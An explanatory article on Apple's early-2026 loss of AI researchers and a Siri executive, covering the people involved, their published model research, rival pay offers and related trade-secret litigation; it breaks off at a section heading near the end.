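# Apple's loss of AI researchers and a Siri executive in early 2026

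## Apple's AI teams and the report of 30 January 2026

On 30 January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Apple had lost at least four more artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, along with one of the most senior executives working on Siri, its voice assistant. The researchers came from the group that builds Apple's own AI models, and most of the five went to Meta or Google. Apple was still working on an overhaul of Siri that it had promised in June 2024 and repeatedly delayed. Earlier in January it had agreed to base its next generation of models on Google's.

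### Siri, Apple Intelligence and foundation models

Siri has been part of the iPhone since October 2011. Users speak or type requests, and it sets timers, sends messages or looks up the weather. Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI features in its operating systems, which proofread and rewrite text, summarise notifications and generate images. Apple announced it in June 2024 and began releasing it that October. The same announcement included a personalised Siri that would draw on the user's own data, recognise what was on the screen and act inside apps. Apple still had not released the personalised Siri in January 2026.

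These features run on foundation models, which are large AI models that a company trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses, such as answering questions or summarising mail. Each model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well.

Apple calls its own AI models the Apple Foundation Models, and the group that makes them is known as AFM. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), a technical report from the company, describes two of them. One has about 3 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a phone. The other is larger and runs on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests too demanding for the device. At the time of the departures, the models on people's phones were the AFM team's own. In June 2026 Apple presented a third generation under the same name, made up of five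 models "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

### Building a model and building a product

According to Apple's 2025 technical report, the AFM team gathered text from hundreds of billions of web pages with a crawler called Applebot. The researchers found that some of their older filtering rules had discarded useful text, so they relaxed those rules and relied more on model-based filters. Next came pre-training, the long and expensive run in which a model learns to predict text. For the server model, this took 8,192 of Google's TPU chips and 13.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

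A freshly pre-trained model is not much use as an assistant. In post-training, the team gave it worked examples to imitate and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced answers, a scoring system rated them, and the training process shifted the weights towards answers that scored well. For many prompts the scorer was a second model, which the team had trained on people's preferences, though human graders disagreed on 20 to 30% of the comparisons Apple sampled. Finally, the team compressed the models. It cut the one on the phone from 16 bits per weight to 2, which lowered its score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, from 67.8 to 64.4.

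Individual features then run on the shared model through adapters, small sets of extra weights that suit the model to one task. Because the features share a model, the team that builds it has unusual influence inside the company. Apple found that better general post-training improved all the features, and a weak base model presumably holds them all back.

A product team starts with a model that someone else has made. If the product is an assistant, it has to turn speech into text, work out what the user wants, and decide whether to answer directly or operate an app, all fast enough that people keep using it. When Apple reorganized the Siri team in April 2025, it put separate managers in charge of the user experience, the underlying architecture, voice and speech, and how Siri determines its response to a user, according to a Bloomberg list that 9to5Mac quoted. Stuart Bowers, the Siri executive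 in the January 2026 story, took the last of these jobs. Model work and product work overlap somewhat, and Bowers had previously led teams for data, training and evaluation.

Apple also tests single features more narrowly than whole models. Its graders compare whole models on broad skills such as reasoning, summarising and coding. One feature in the technical report makes a calendar entry from a photograph of a flyer, and it is tested on whether it gets the date and place right.

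A product team can therefore build its product on another company's model. Using Google's technology may well have made work easier for the people responsible for Siri, but it took away some of the most visible work that the people building Apple's models could have hoped to do. This is an inference from how the teams divided their labour, though it fits what Bloomberg reported about the model builders' mood.

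The size of the AFM team is uncertain. In July 2025, *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta's hiring spree* (Gurman, 2025) put it at roughly 100 people. A month later, MacRumors' *Apple's Real AI Crisis Isn't Siri* (2025) gave a figure of 50 to 60 for what it called the core team, so the two figures may not count the same people. AppleInsider, citing The Information, reported that more than half of the team had come from Google.

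Apple's technical report ends with a list of several hundred contributors in random order. It includes all four researchers in Bloomberg's story and the team's head, Zhifeng Chen. Apple's list confirms that the four worked on the models, but not what each of them did. The list is far too long to include only the AFM team.

### Who reported to whom

In January 2026, Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, oversaw both the model builders and the Siri team. Chen ran the AFM team and reported to Amar Subramanya, a vice president who reported to Federighi. Apple had hired Subramanya from Microsoft, and he had earlier spent 16 years at Google. Chen had taken over the AFM team in July 2025, when Ruoming Pang left for Meta. Most of the engineers had reported directly to Pang, and Gurman wrote that the new structure would put a layer of managers between them and Chen.

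Siri was managed separately by Mike Rockwell, who had earlier led work on the Vision Pro headset. Bowers reported to Rockwell. Rockwell reported to Federighi, according to Bloomberg's reporting of March 2025, which Fortune (2025) summarised when Rockwell took over Siri.

Apple has confirmed the upper part of this chart. Apple (2025) announced in a press release on 1 December that Subramanya would lead foundation models, machine learning research, and AI safety and evaluation, and would report to Federighi. It also credited Federighi with overseeing the work on personalised Siri. Bloomberg is the source for the positions of Chen and Bowers.

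Two former managers of the AFM team were still at Apple but no longer in the team's reporting chain. John Giannandrea, previously the head of AI, was staying on as an adviser until he retired in the spring. Daphne Luong, who had overseen the team until the end of 2025, still reported to Giannandrea but, according to Bloomberg, had no operational responsibilities.

So the departures affected two separate branches of Federighi's organisation. One sentence in the January article describes "the recent departures" as coming from the AFM team, which is true of the four researchers but not of Bowers, who worked for Rockwell.

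### What Bloomberg reported

The story appeared on Friday 30 January at 6:53 pm UTC, according to the timestamp on Bloomberg Law's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026). Many newspapers reprinted it on Monday 2 February, so later accounts often date it to early February. Malaysia's The Star, for example, ran it as *Apple loses more AI researchers and a Siri executive in latest departures*. Mark Gurman reported the story and had also broken the news about Pang, as Miller noted in *Apple loses more AI researchers, Siri exec to Google and Meta* the same day.

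Bloomberg reported that Apple had lost "at least four more" AI researchers in "recent weeks", as well as Bowers. Yinfei Yang had left to start a company, Haoxuan You had joined Meta's superintelligence research arm, Bailin Wang was working on recommendations at Meta, and Zirui Wang and Bowers had gone to Google DeepMind. Bloomberg gave no exact dates for these moves.

The sourcing is thin, but normal for personnel news. For the moves of Yang, You and Bailin Wang, Bloomberg cited "people familiar with the matter", who asked not to be named because the moves had not been announced. It reported the moves of Zirui Wang and Bowers without separate attribution, probably relying on the same people. Spokespeople for Apple, Google and Meta declined to comment.

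AppleInsider wrote that Apple "didn't dispute the departures" and had restated its commitment to AI research, but quoted no statement from the company. AppleInsider and Miller added that Bowers would work on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The text that The Star carried gives only Google DeepMind as Bowers's destination.

The account of who went where is still credible because it consists of specific claims about named people, and any of them, or any of three large companies, could have contradicted it. AppleInsider also treated the moves as fact, though it thought the departures had little significance.

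Bloomberg's explanation of the departures is less well supported. It reported that the decision to outsource some technology to Google had "rankled staff", and that Apple had lost well over a dozen AI researchers in six months, with many of those exits "stemming from" that decision. It cited no source for either claim, not even an anonymous one. It quoted none of the five and gave no reason for any individual departure. The second claim is also about the larger group, so the "many" might not include any of the people in the headline.

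Taken literally, the six months before 30 January began at the end of July 2025, so the count leaves out Pang, whose exit Gurman had reported on 7 July. The count also covers AI researchers across Apple, some of whom may not have belonged to the AFM team.

Some earlier evidence supports the claim about resentment. In the July article, Gurman wrote that Apple's new AI leadership was exploring models from OpenAI or Anthropic for Siri, that these discussions had hurt morale on the AFM team, and that several engineers were telling colleagues they planned to leave. This is not independent confirmation, because the same reporter was again relying on unnamed people. But the article appeared half a year before the Google agreement, which makes it harder to dismiss the complaint as an explanation invented afterwards. The article also said Meta was offering engineers far more than Apple paid for similar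 work. An engineer who was annoyed about outsourcing and had an offer from Meta had two reasons to leave, and Bloomberg's reporting does not show how much each mattered.

Bloomberg reported that Apple was preparing two new versions of Siri, a near-term update that would use personal data and a later one with a chatbot-style interface, and that both would run on models developed by Google's team. Apple was keeping its own models for on-device Apple Intelligence features, so the AFM team still had work, though in a less prominent role. Bloomberg thought Apple was unlikely to depend on outside partners indefinitely.

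AppleInsider instead explained the departures as "about Silicon Valley-average churn" among Apple's AI engineers. That may be true, but the site gave no departure rate for either Apple or Silicon Valley, so its explanation is no better supported by published evidence than Bloomberg's claim about motives.

### A record quarter and a falling share price

The story came out one day after Apple (2026) reported some of the best results in its history, on 29 January. Revenue for the quarter that ended on 27 December 2025 was $143.8 billion, up 16% on the year before, and the iPhone had its best quarter ever. iPhone sales came to more than $85 billion, up 23% according to Fortune (2026), and total revenue was well above the $138.5 billion that analysts had expected.

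Apple's shares rose only 0.2% in after-hours trading. Fortune wrote that Tim Cook, then chief executive, had "shockingly little to say" about a vision for AI. Cook did tell analysts that Apple had chosen Google's technology because it would provide "the most capable foundation" for Apple's models.

The quarter ended before January, and its standout product was a new phone, the iPhone 17, so these results are not evidence about the departures. They do explain why Bloomberg contrasted record sales with a troubled AI division. Bloomberg also wrote that Apple's AI challenges had "contributed to a stock slump this year".

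Bloomberg's own markets coverage makes that link look weak. A day earlier, in *Apple results to give clues on how hard memory prices are biting*, Vlastelica had attributed the same slump, a fall of more than 10% in Apple's shares since 2 December, at least partly to the cost of memory chips. Spot prices for DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, had risen almost 400% since the end of September, and memory makes up 10% to 20% of the cost of building a smartphone.

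Vlastelica reported that investors were becoming more positive about Apple on AI because of the Google agreement, which they saw as support for its policy of spending far less on AI than its rivals. The two stories can both be right, since "contributed" is a modest claim and years of disappointment over Siri may have made some shareholders quicker to sell. But neither includes a figure for how much of the fall was due to AI, and the shares had dropped by more than a tenth before Bloomberg reported that the five had left.

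## The five people who left and the work they had done

Three of the four researchers, Yinfei Yang, Haoxuan You and Zirui Wang, had worked together on models that handle both images and text. The fourth, Bailin Wang, had worked on reducing the memory that language models use. Stuart Bowers ran part of Siri, a job that AppleInsider described as closer to product execution than to research. Yang's move is the best documented of the five because Yang's company has since announced its investors and released a product. Bloomberg's report is still the source for the other four destinations.

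### Haoxuan You, Yinfei Yang and the Ferret models

Haoxuan You first worked at Apple as an intern from Columbia University. During that internship, Haoxuan You, Haotian Zhang and colleagues built a model that can answer questions about one marked part of a picture (*Ferret*, 2023). The two shared first authorship of the paper. Zirui Wang was a co-author, and Yang was listed last, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher.

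Ferret can do referring, which means describing a region of an image that a person has marked, and grounding, which means locating an object from a description. One referring question was about the purpose of a marked part of a motorcycle. Ferret correctly identified the part as a shock absorber, while a rival model, Shikra, gave the answer "leg".

The simplest way to describe a region to a language model is to give its coordinates, and Ferret does this by dividing each axis of the image into 1,000 steps. But two overlapping objects can have almost the same bounding box, so the researchers added a second description based on the image itself. The software takes the visual features at 512 random points inside the marked shape. It then keeps 128 well-spaced points, blends each with its 24 nearest neighbours, and repeats this to get 32. It combines the features of those 32 points into a single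 vector, which goes into the language model with the words of the question. For grounding, the model writes the coordinates of a box straight after the noun that names the object.

Haoxuan You and colleagues trained Ferret on 1.1 million examples. About 95,000 of these were meant to stop the model from inventing objects, and many were requests to find things that were not in the picture. In a test of 2,667 questions, the model had to choose which of two nearby objects was in the marked region, so guessing would score 50%. The larger version of Ferret scored 80.5% when the region was a box, compared with 67.7% for Shikra, the best of the earlier models. It also scored 71% on freehand scribbles, which the earlier models could not take as input.

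The researchers then tested which parts of the system mattered. Replacing their new point-sampling method with an older one lowered the smaller model's score on boxes from 79.4% to 77.2%. Training without the grounding examples lowered it to 75.6%, so those examples seem to have mattered at least as much as the new sampling method. Training the larger version took about five days on eight graphics processors, a small job for a company like Apple, so computing power was not the obstacle.

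Phone screens are harder than photographs. They are long and narrow, and an icon may cover less than 0.1% of the area, so it can vanish when software shrinks the whole screen to the size the model accepts. Keen You, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Ferret-UI*, dealt with this by cutting each screen in two and giving the model both halves along with the full view. Yang was a co-author. (Keen You and Haoxuan You are different people.)

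The original Ferret scored 13.3 on questions about marked items on iPhone screens. Training the same design on screens raised the score to 80.5, and splitting each screen image in two added about two more points. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's model for images, scored 61.3 but was better at the advanced tasks, such as explaining what a whole screen was for.

*Ferret-UI* came out in April 2024, two months before Apple promised a Siri that would recognise what was on the screen and act inside apps. To press a button, an assistant has to locate it on the screen, which is a grounding problem. Neither paper shows that Apple put Ferret into Siri, and the two projects may share only a goal.

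By September 2025 Yang and Haoxuan You were two of the core authors on *MANZANO* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which describes a more ambitious system designed to both understand and generate images. The two skills tend to conflict. Understanding works best when the model receives an image as continuous numbers, which preserve fine detail such as small print. Generation is easier when the image is a sequence of discrete tokens, because the model can then predict the next piece of a picture just as it predicts the next word.

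Earlier systems often used two separate encoders, so the language model had to process two unrelated kinds of image data. Manzano has one encoder with two small adapters. One adapter outputs continuous numbers, and the other rounds them to one of about 64,000 codes. To make a picture, the language model predicts a sequence of codes, and a separate decoder turns them into pixels.

Li and colleagues compared the three designs using a small language model with 1 billion parameters. On images full of text, such as documents and charts, the shared encoder scored 73.3, two encoders scored 72.0, and codes alone scored 62.3. On GenEval, which tests image generation, the shared encoder and codes alone both scored 77, while two encoders scored 65. So the shared encoder avoided most of the usual trade-off, at least at that size.

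Bloomberg did not say what job Haoxuan You took at Meta, but experience with models that both read and produce images would be useful at almost any large AI lab.

### Yang's company

Yang left to start Elorian, a Palo Alto start-up that builds models for visual reasoning. Bloomberg did not name the company in January, but Fast Company Middle East's *This new AI model thinks in images, not just words* (2026) identifies Yang as its co-founder with Andrew Dai, who had spent 14 years at Google Brain and DeepMind.

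Elorian announced its launch on 9 April 2026 with $55 million in funding and a $300 million valuation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026). WSGR, the law firm that advised the company, named Striker Ventures, Menlo Ventures and Altimeter as the lead investors. Nvidia and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also invested.

Dai complains that leading models write and code well but cannot reliably count the cups on a table. He told Fast Company Middle East that he left Google partly because it was giving less computing power to research on visual reasoning. The article gives no reason for Yang's departure from Apple.

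The company has published some evidence for the complaint. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a test of 522 questions about images and short videos, such as which way the wind is blowing in a photograph of a flag. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. Elorian has an interest in showing that its rivals' models do badly, but it built the test with another company, Scale AI, and the gap is very large.

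Elorian released its first model, Glimpse, on 16 October. Most models process an image once and then reason in text. Glimpse can look at the image again as it works, crop a detail or run code to analyse it, according to the Taiwanese news report *Elorian AI 推首款模型 Glimpse AI 圖像推理突破僅理解限制* (林, 2026). In Elorian's own evaluation, Glimpse beat GPT-6 Astra at reasoning about scientific figures and captioning short videos, although a small team built it with only a few hundred graphics processors.

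The idea departs less from existing models than some of the publicity suggests. OpenAI added similar cropping and zooming to its models in 2025, as 林 notes. Ferret and Manzano both feed visual features directly into the language model, so Fast Company Middle East oversimplified when it wrote that ordinary models turn a picture into a description in words and reason about that. The idea also has some continuity with Yang's work at Apple. *Ferret-UI* cut every screen in the same way to preserve small details, whereas Glimpse can select areas to examine more closely.

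Elorian plans to sell first to businesses with a lot of video, including robotics companies, laboratories and media firms, and hopes eventually to control robots. None of this competes directly with Siri, so the senior researcher who left Apple for Elorian did not join an obvious rival.

### Bailin Wang and the memory problem

To keep track of what it has read, a language model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token in each of its layers. To produce the next token, it compares a new vector, called the query, with all the stored keys and averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. This process is called attention. The stored keys and values, known as the KV cache, grow with every token, and on a phone they take up memory that apps also need.

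One remedy is a sliding window, in which most layers attend only to the most recent tokens. But those layers can't access anything outside the window, so designers have tended to be cautious and use windows of about 4,096 tokens, which save no memory on shorter conversations.

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *RATTENTION*, looked for a way to use a much smaller window. Bailin Wang was the first author and Ruoming Pang, who then led the AFM team, was the last. Their method keeps a compressed summary of everything that has dropped out of the window. The summary is a table of numbers, S, whose size never changes. For each token t, with key k and value v, the model updates it as follows:

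S(t) = S(t−1) + φ(k(t))ᵀ v(t)

Here φ is a fixed function that transforms the key. Multiplying the transformed key by the value gives a small table, which the model adds to the running total. If the window covers the last w tokens, the model computes φ(q(t)) S(t−w−1) to look up its query q in the older total, which contains only tokens from before the window. It then scales this result and the output of ordinary attention inside the window, and adds the two. The method adds almost no parameters because it reuses vectors the model already computes.

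The 3-billion-parameter test model had 56 layers. Based on its published dimensions, full attention over 4,096 tokens would take about 470 megabytes of memory at 16 bits per number. Using a 512-token window in three out of four layers, plus the summaries, would reduce that to roughly 170 megabytes.

Wang and colleagues found that the method mostly preserved quality. In a 12-billion-parameter model trained on passages of 8,192 tokens, a window of 512 with the summary scored 52.9 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 52.4 for full attention and 50.8 for a plain sliding window of 4,096. After its longest training run, the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with the summary than with full attention, scoring 55.6 against 56.7.

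The method did much better than full attention on texts longer than any the model had seen in training. After training on texts of 4,096 tokens, the small model scored 66.3 on a long-text benchmark at 8,192 tokens, while full attention scored 2.9. The researchers also calculated that generation could be up to about 60% faster than with a window of 4,096 tokens, but this was a theoretical estimate for a data-centre chip, and they left the engineering for later.

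Apple does not seem to have used the method in the models it described a month later. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes a server model with the same pattern of three windowed layers to one full layer, but with a window of 4,096. The phone model instead saved memory by letting the last 37.5% of its layers reuse the keys and values of earlier ones. Bailin Wang's work was therefore probably an option for later models rather than part of the ones people were using.

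Bailin Wang's new field at Meta is recommendations, presumably the systems that choose which posts and videos people see. Wang's expertise may well carry over, because such systems also have to process long histories quickly.

### Zirui Wang, a possible manager

Zirui Wang co-authored *Ferret* and *MANZANO*. In July 2025, people close to the AFM team told Gurman that Zirui Wang, Chong Wang, Chung-Cheng Chiu and Guoli Yin were possible candidates for the new layer of managers under Zhifeng Chen.

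A team that had just lost its leader singled out Zirui Wang and three others as potential managers. Gurman's article does not establish that Wang got the job, and about half a year later Wang left. Replacing a candidate like that is harder than hiring a good researcher, because a newcomer does not know the team or its models.

Google DeepMind was helping Apple build its next models, so some of Zirui Wang's work there may have ended up in Apple's products. However, Bloomberg did not say that Wang's new job was related to Apple.

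### Stuart Bowers, from the car to Siri

Bowers had been a top leader of Apple's abandoned self-driving car project. He then became one of the managers responsible for turning Siri around, according to the Bloomberg report in The Star.

His last job at Apple, overseeing how Siri responds to a user, covered a large part of what makes an assistant useful. Suppose someone says, "Send her the photos from Saturday." The software has to work out who "her" is, find the right photographs, choose a messaging app and decide whether to check with the user first. Apple's models can make tool calls, which are structured requests for an app's code to carry out, but somebody still has to decide which tools the model may use and what happens when the right action is unclear. Those decisions matter because a mistake could send private photographs to the wrong person, which is much worse than a wrong answer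 about the weather.

Bowers's work on self-driving cars may have been relevant to Siri, because a self-driving car, like Siri, has to choose an action from incomplete information and recognise when it should not act. This is an inference from the two jobs, as Apple has not explained why it chose Bowers.

Neither Miller nor AppleInsider gave Bowers's title at Google or said which part of Gemini he would work on.

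### What leaves with a researcher and what stays

Apple kept the code, the training data and the trained models. The data is probably the most valuable thing it kept, because the Ferret results suggest that good data can matter more than a clever design. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes how Apple collected more than 10 billion pairs of images and text from the web for its 2025 models and generated over 5 billion more captions.

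Apple also keeps the methods its researchers published, but other companies can learn from them too. Haoxuan You and colleagues described Ferret in detail and promised to release its code and data. Meta could learn how Ferret works from that description, so it more likely hired Haoxuan You for future work.

Much of a researcher's value lies in knowing what to try and what has already failed. Wang and colleagues reported several failures, including more elaborate versions of the running summary that brought no improvement, but they could only suggest why. Papers also normally leave out most of the experiments behind them. Each of the team's longest training runs took nine days, so a successor who unknowingly repeats a failed idea at that scale could lose more than a week.

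Training recipes have the same problem. Li and colleagues report that they weighted text errors twice as heavily as image errors when training Manzano. Anyone at Apple can copy that setting, but someone who wants to change the model also needs to know how sensitive the results are to it and what went wrong at other values. That knowledge may exist only in private notes or people's memories.

Large teams do offer some protection, because no single departure would leave Apple without anyone who understood the system. *MM1* (2024), an Apple study of how to train models on images and text, credits ten people with designing and training the underlying language models, and others with the data, the evaluation tools and the connection between vision and language.

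The protection weakens when colleagues leave together. The Manzano paper had 27 authors, and by September 2025 it marked two of them, Pang and Bowen Zhang, as having done the work while at Apple. Haotian Zhang, Zhe Gan and Xianzhi Du, who had worked on both Ferret and Manzano, did not have that mark, so some of the group's shared experience was still at Apple then. After Yang, Haoxuan You and Zirui Wang left, at least five of the 27 were gone.

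When Bowers left, Apple kept his engineers and their software but lost his knowledge of why the team had made its choices and whom to ask for help in other departments. A new manager would have to learn both. Relationships with other departments matter more for Siri than for a small research group because Siri depends on so many of them.

AppleInsider argued that losing individuals does not derail Apple, because the company still controls the operating system and the hardware and can put features on hundreds of millions of devices. Those advantages are good evidence that Apple could survive the departures, but it had the same advantages throughout the years when Siri fell behind, so they are weaker evidence that the departures did little harm.

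## What rivals paid and how Apple tried to keep staff

In the summer of 2025, Meta began offering some of Apple's model builders several times what Apple paid them. The published figures are for other members of the AFM team, not the five people in Bloomberg's story. The best-documented case is Ruoming Pang, the team's former head.

### From an offer to a resignation

A move usually starts when a recruiter or former colleague contacts a researcher and an offer follows. The researcher compares the offer with their current pay, and much of that comparison depends on stock. Large technology companies pay senior staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest (pass to the employee) in instalments over several years. Anyone who resigns loses the instalments that have not yet vested.

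The new employer can cover that cost with a signing bonus. Meta sometimes pays a larger bonus to people who would give up valuable start-up equity, according to Bloomberg reporting in 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M*. The old employer can make a counter-offer.

In an example with invented numbers, an Apple engineer earns $1 million a year, $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in stock, and has three years of stock, worth $1.8 million, left to vest. A rival offers $3 million a year. Over three years, the engineer would earn $3 million by staying, including the unvested stock, and $9 million by leaving. The engineer would therefore earn $6 million more by leaving, even after giving up the stock. A 20% raise from Apple would close only $600,000 of that gap.

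If the rival offers $1.1 million a year instead, the gain from leaving shrinks to $300,000 over three years, and Apple could offset it with a modest new stock grant. Counter-offers therefore work best when the rival's offer is only somewhat better.

A manager who has left can also help a rival recruit former colleagues, because the manager knows who is good and who is restless. The Decoder's *Meta is luring more top AI researchers from Apple with million-dollar deals* (2025) reports that Meta hired two of Pang's close colleagues, Mark Lee and Tom Gunter, less than two weeks after the news of Pang's move. Lee had been Pang's first major hire at Apple. Gunter had left Apple in June, before the news about Pang, and worked briefly at another AI company, so Pang may have drawn Gunter to Meta but probably didn't prompt the departure from Apple.

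### The gap between Apple and Meta

Meta already seemed to pay more than Apple for ordinary research posts. Apple's public filings listed pay of $114,100 to $312,200 for machine learning researchers, according to Mathrubhumi's *Apple’s public filings reveal competitive salaries for software engineers*. Fortune (2025) put research scientists at Meta between $305,000 and $581,000. The two ranges may not include the same kinds of pay, and stock and bonuses can double or triple a package.

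The offers to Apple's model builders were much larger. 9to5Mac's *Mark Zuckerberg’s war chest is Apple’s newest hurdle in the AI race* cited Bloomberg's reporting that some members of the AFM team had received offers of $10 million to $40 million a year, and that companies such as Meta were offering two to four times people's current pay. If both figures described the same people, they would already have been earning at least $2.5 million a year, far more than the published salaries suggest, even with generous stock awards. The eight-figure offers probably went to a few senior researchers, while the multiples describe a wider group.

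OpenAI and Meta disagreed about how common Meta's huge offers were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta was offering many of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Meta employees that Altman was "just being dishonest" in implying that everyone got such an offer. Both had a reason to slant their accounts, since Altman was trying to keep staff and Bosworth was addressing colleagues who had presumably not received $100 million.

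Even the lower figures were hard for Apple to match. In July 2025 it began offering raises to some AFM engineers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in iDownloadBlog's *Meta poaches two more key members of Apple’s AI team*, but Bloomberg did not give the amounts. Meta was often promising "several multiples" of Apple's pay, so an ordinary raise would have left most of the gap.

Yinfei Yang's departure to start a company does not fit this account well. Founders usually give up a secure income for a stake that may become worthless, so a bigger salary from Apple might have made little difference.

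### Ruoming Pang's two moves

Pang earned a doctorate at Princeton and spent about 15 years at Google, where he co-founded Zanzibar, the system that controls who has access to what across its products, according to Business Today. Apple hired him in 2021, and he ran the AFM team until July 2025.

When Gurman broke the news of Pang's move to Meta, he described the package as worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Within days Bloomberg reported a total of more than $200 million over several years, in a story carried by The Japan Times. The two figures are roughly consistent, since $200 million over four years would be $50 million a year. Meta's packages for this group combined a salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares as the largest part, so iDownloadBlog was wrong to call the money a signing bonus. Pang would receive the full amount only if he stayed and the shares did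 well.

Apple did not try to match the offer, because it was far above what the company paid any leader except Tim Cook. 9to5Mac wrote that it exceeded even Cook's pay, which goes further than Bloomberg's text. Apple could easily have afforded it. The difficulty was probably that paying the manager of about 100 people more than the executives above him would have given those executives, and many of his team, a reason to ask for more.

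Pang oversaw the infrastructure for training and running AI models at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division building Meta's next generation of models. He left for OpenAI in February 2026, after about seven months. Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team* attributes the news to The Information, which cited an OpenAI spokesperson and reported that OpenAI had pursued Pang for several months.

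Pang probably gave up a great deal of unvested pay. If the $200 million had vested evenly over four years, he would have received about $29 million after seven months and forfeited about $171 million. The real schedule is not public, and a large signing bonus would change these figures. OpenAI's offer is also unknown. It may have made up the loss, or Pang may have wanted the job enough to accept less.

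One of the largest pay packages in the industry did not keep Pang at Meta for a year. If Apple had matched Meta's offer in July 2025, it might have kept him only a few months longer. Pang is an extreme case, though. Most engineers do not have several of the world's richest AI companies competing for them, and unvested stock is probably more effective at keeping them.

### "Open season"

Aaron Sines, who directs AI recruiting at the agency Razoroo, told the Financial Times in August 2025 that Pang's exit signalled "a crisis of confidence around what is to come". Many of Razoroo's client companies had concluded that it was "open season" on Apple. Sines had also seen AI researchers in general become much more interested in new jobs after the news of Pang's pay.

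Employers came to think that Apple's staff would listen to offers, and separately, researchers everywhere learned how much a rival might pay. Recruiters profit when people change jobs, so Sines had an incentive to describe a busy market, but was at least reporting what clients had told Razoroo.

Sines estimated that only one or two thousand people in the world have real experience of developing and deploying foundation models. If that is right, and if everyone on the AFM team counts, a team of 50 to 100 people would make up between 2.5% and 10% of that group. That would make the team an obvious place for rivals to recruit, regardless of morale at Apple.

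9to5Mac's *Senior AI researchers desert Apple amid ‘a crisis of confidence’* warned of a self-fulfilling prophecy in which people leave because they think Apple is too far behind, which leaves it without the people it needs to catch up. Cook had held a rare all-hands meeting shortly before, where staff discussed Apple's need to "win" in AI. One former Apple executive told the Financial Times that Cook was responding to a narrative that had "gotten away from him".

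### What the law lets people take with them

A non-compete agreement stops a departing employee from working for a competitor for some months. Many places allow these agreements, but Section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code in California, where Apple has its headquarters, makes nearly all of them void, with a few exceptions, such as for people who sell a business. The rule applies even when the new employer is a supplier, so Apple could not have used a non-compete to keep Zirui Wang or Stuart Bowers from joining Google DeepMind while Google was helping to build Apple's next models.

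Trade secret law still limits what people can do in the new job. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Someone leaving the AFM team may use their general skill and experience, but may not take or use Apple's private training code or unreleased product plans. The two are hard to separate in AI research because knowledge of which experiments failed can also be a trade secret, and a researcher can remember that without copying any files.

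Hiring a rival's staff does not by itself prove theft. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a trade secret case by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI did not plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly acquired or used secrets that people hired from xAI brought with them.

In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI on 10 July 2026, Apple accuses Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, of telling job candidates to bring "actual parts" from Apple to their interviews (Gil, 2026, *Apple Is Coming for the People Building OpenAI’s Future*). It also accuses Chang Liu, an engineer who joined OpenAI in January 2026, of keeping a company laptop and downloading dozens of confidential hardware files. A week after suing, Apple had reportedly written to about 40 other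 former employees, asking them to preserve documents and meet its lawyers.

OpenAI denies any interest in other companies' secrets. In October the defendants agreed not to use Apple's confidential information and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that held it. The agreement did not settle whether anyone had taken a trade secret, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

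OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of stealing secrets itself and of punishing people who leave. Shultz (2026), in *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets*, reports that the counterclaim compares Apple to the Hotel California, which guests can never leave. By 1 December, Apple was alleging that OpenAI had stolen 481 trade secrets, according to Dent (2026), in *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets*.

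The case concerns hardware, and Apple has not sued Google or Meta in it. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit could still deter AI staff from leaving, because even someone who has taken nothing may not want to spend months dealing with Apple's lawyers. There is no evidence that Apple intended this effect.

### Raises and stock awards

By December 2025, Apple's executives were seriously concerned about losing engineers. Gurman (2025) reported in *Apple rocked by executive departures, with chip chief at risk of leaving* that the company had told its human resources staff to step up recruitment and retention, and that Cook wanted to prevent further departures by paying key people more.

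Apple's clearest effort to keep staff came in March 2026 and was aimed at hardware staff rather than AI researchers. Apple gave members of its iPhone Product Design team stock worth $200,000 to $400,000, vesting over four years, because OpenAI was recruiting hardware engineers. It had made similar awards in 2021 and 2022 to engineers in chip design, hardware, software and operations, according to MacRumors' *Apple Gives iPhone Designers Bonuses Up to $400K to Counter OpenAI Poaching*.

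An award of $400,000 over four years adds $100,000 a year. For the engineer in the earlier illustration, that would be enough to match an offer of $1.1 million a year, but it would close only a twentieth of the gap with an offer of $3 million. Awards of this size can help Apple keep staff when rivals pay somewhat more, but they would have done little against Meta's offers to the AFM team.

No comparable stock award to AI staff seems to have been reported. The closest equivalent is the July 2025 raises, and it is impossible to tell how well they worked. At least four AFM researchers had left by the following January, but others may have stayed because of the money. Apple may also have made private awards to AI researchers, since Gurman did not identify all the "key talent". Or Apple may have decided that it could not win a bidding war for model builders and no longer needed to once Google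 was supplying much of the technology. Apple has not explained its choice.

The awards did not end the losses in hardware. Sellers (2026) reported in *Apple is losing another executive, Paul Meade, to OpenAI* that in June 2026 Meade, who oversaw development of the Vision Pro headset and Apple's planned smart glasses, was about to leave for OpenAI. Meade worked outside the iPhone team, so his case does not show whether the March awards worked.

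### Johny Srouji, who stayed

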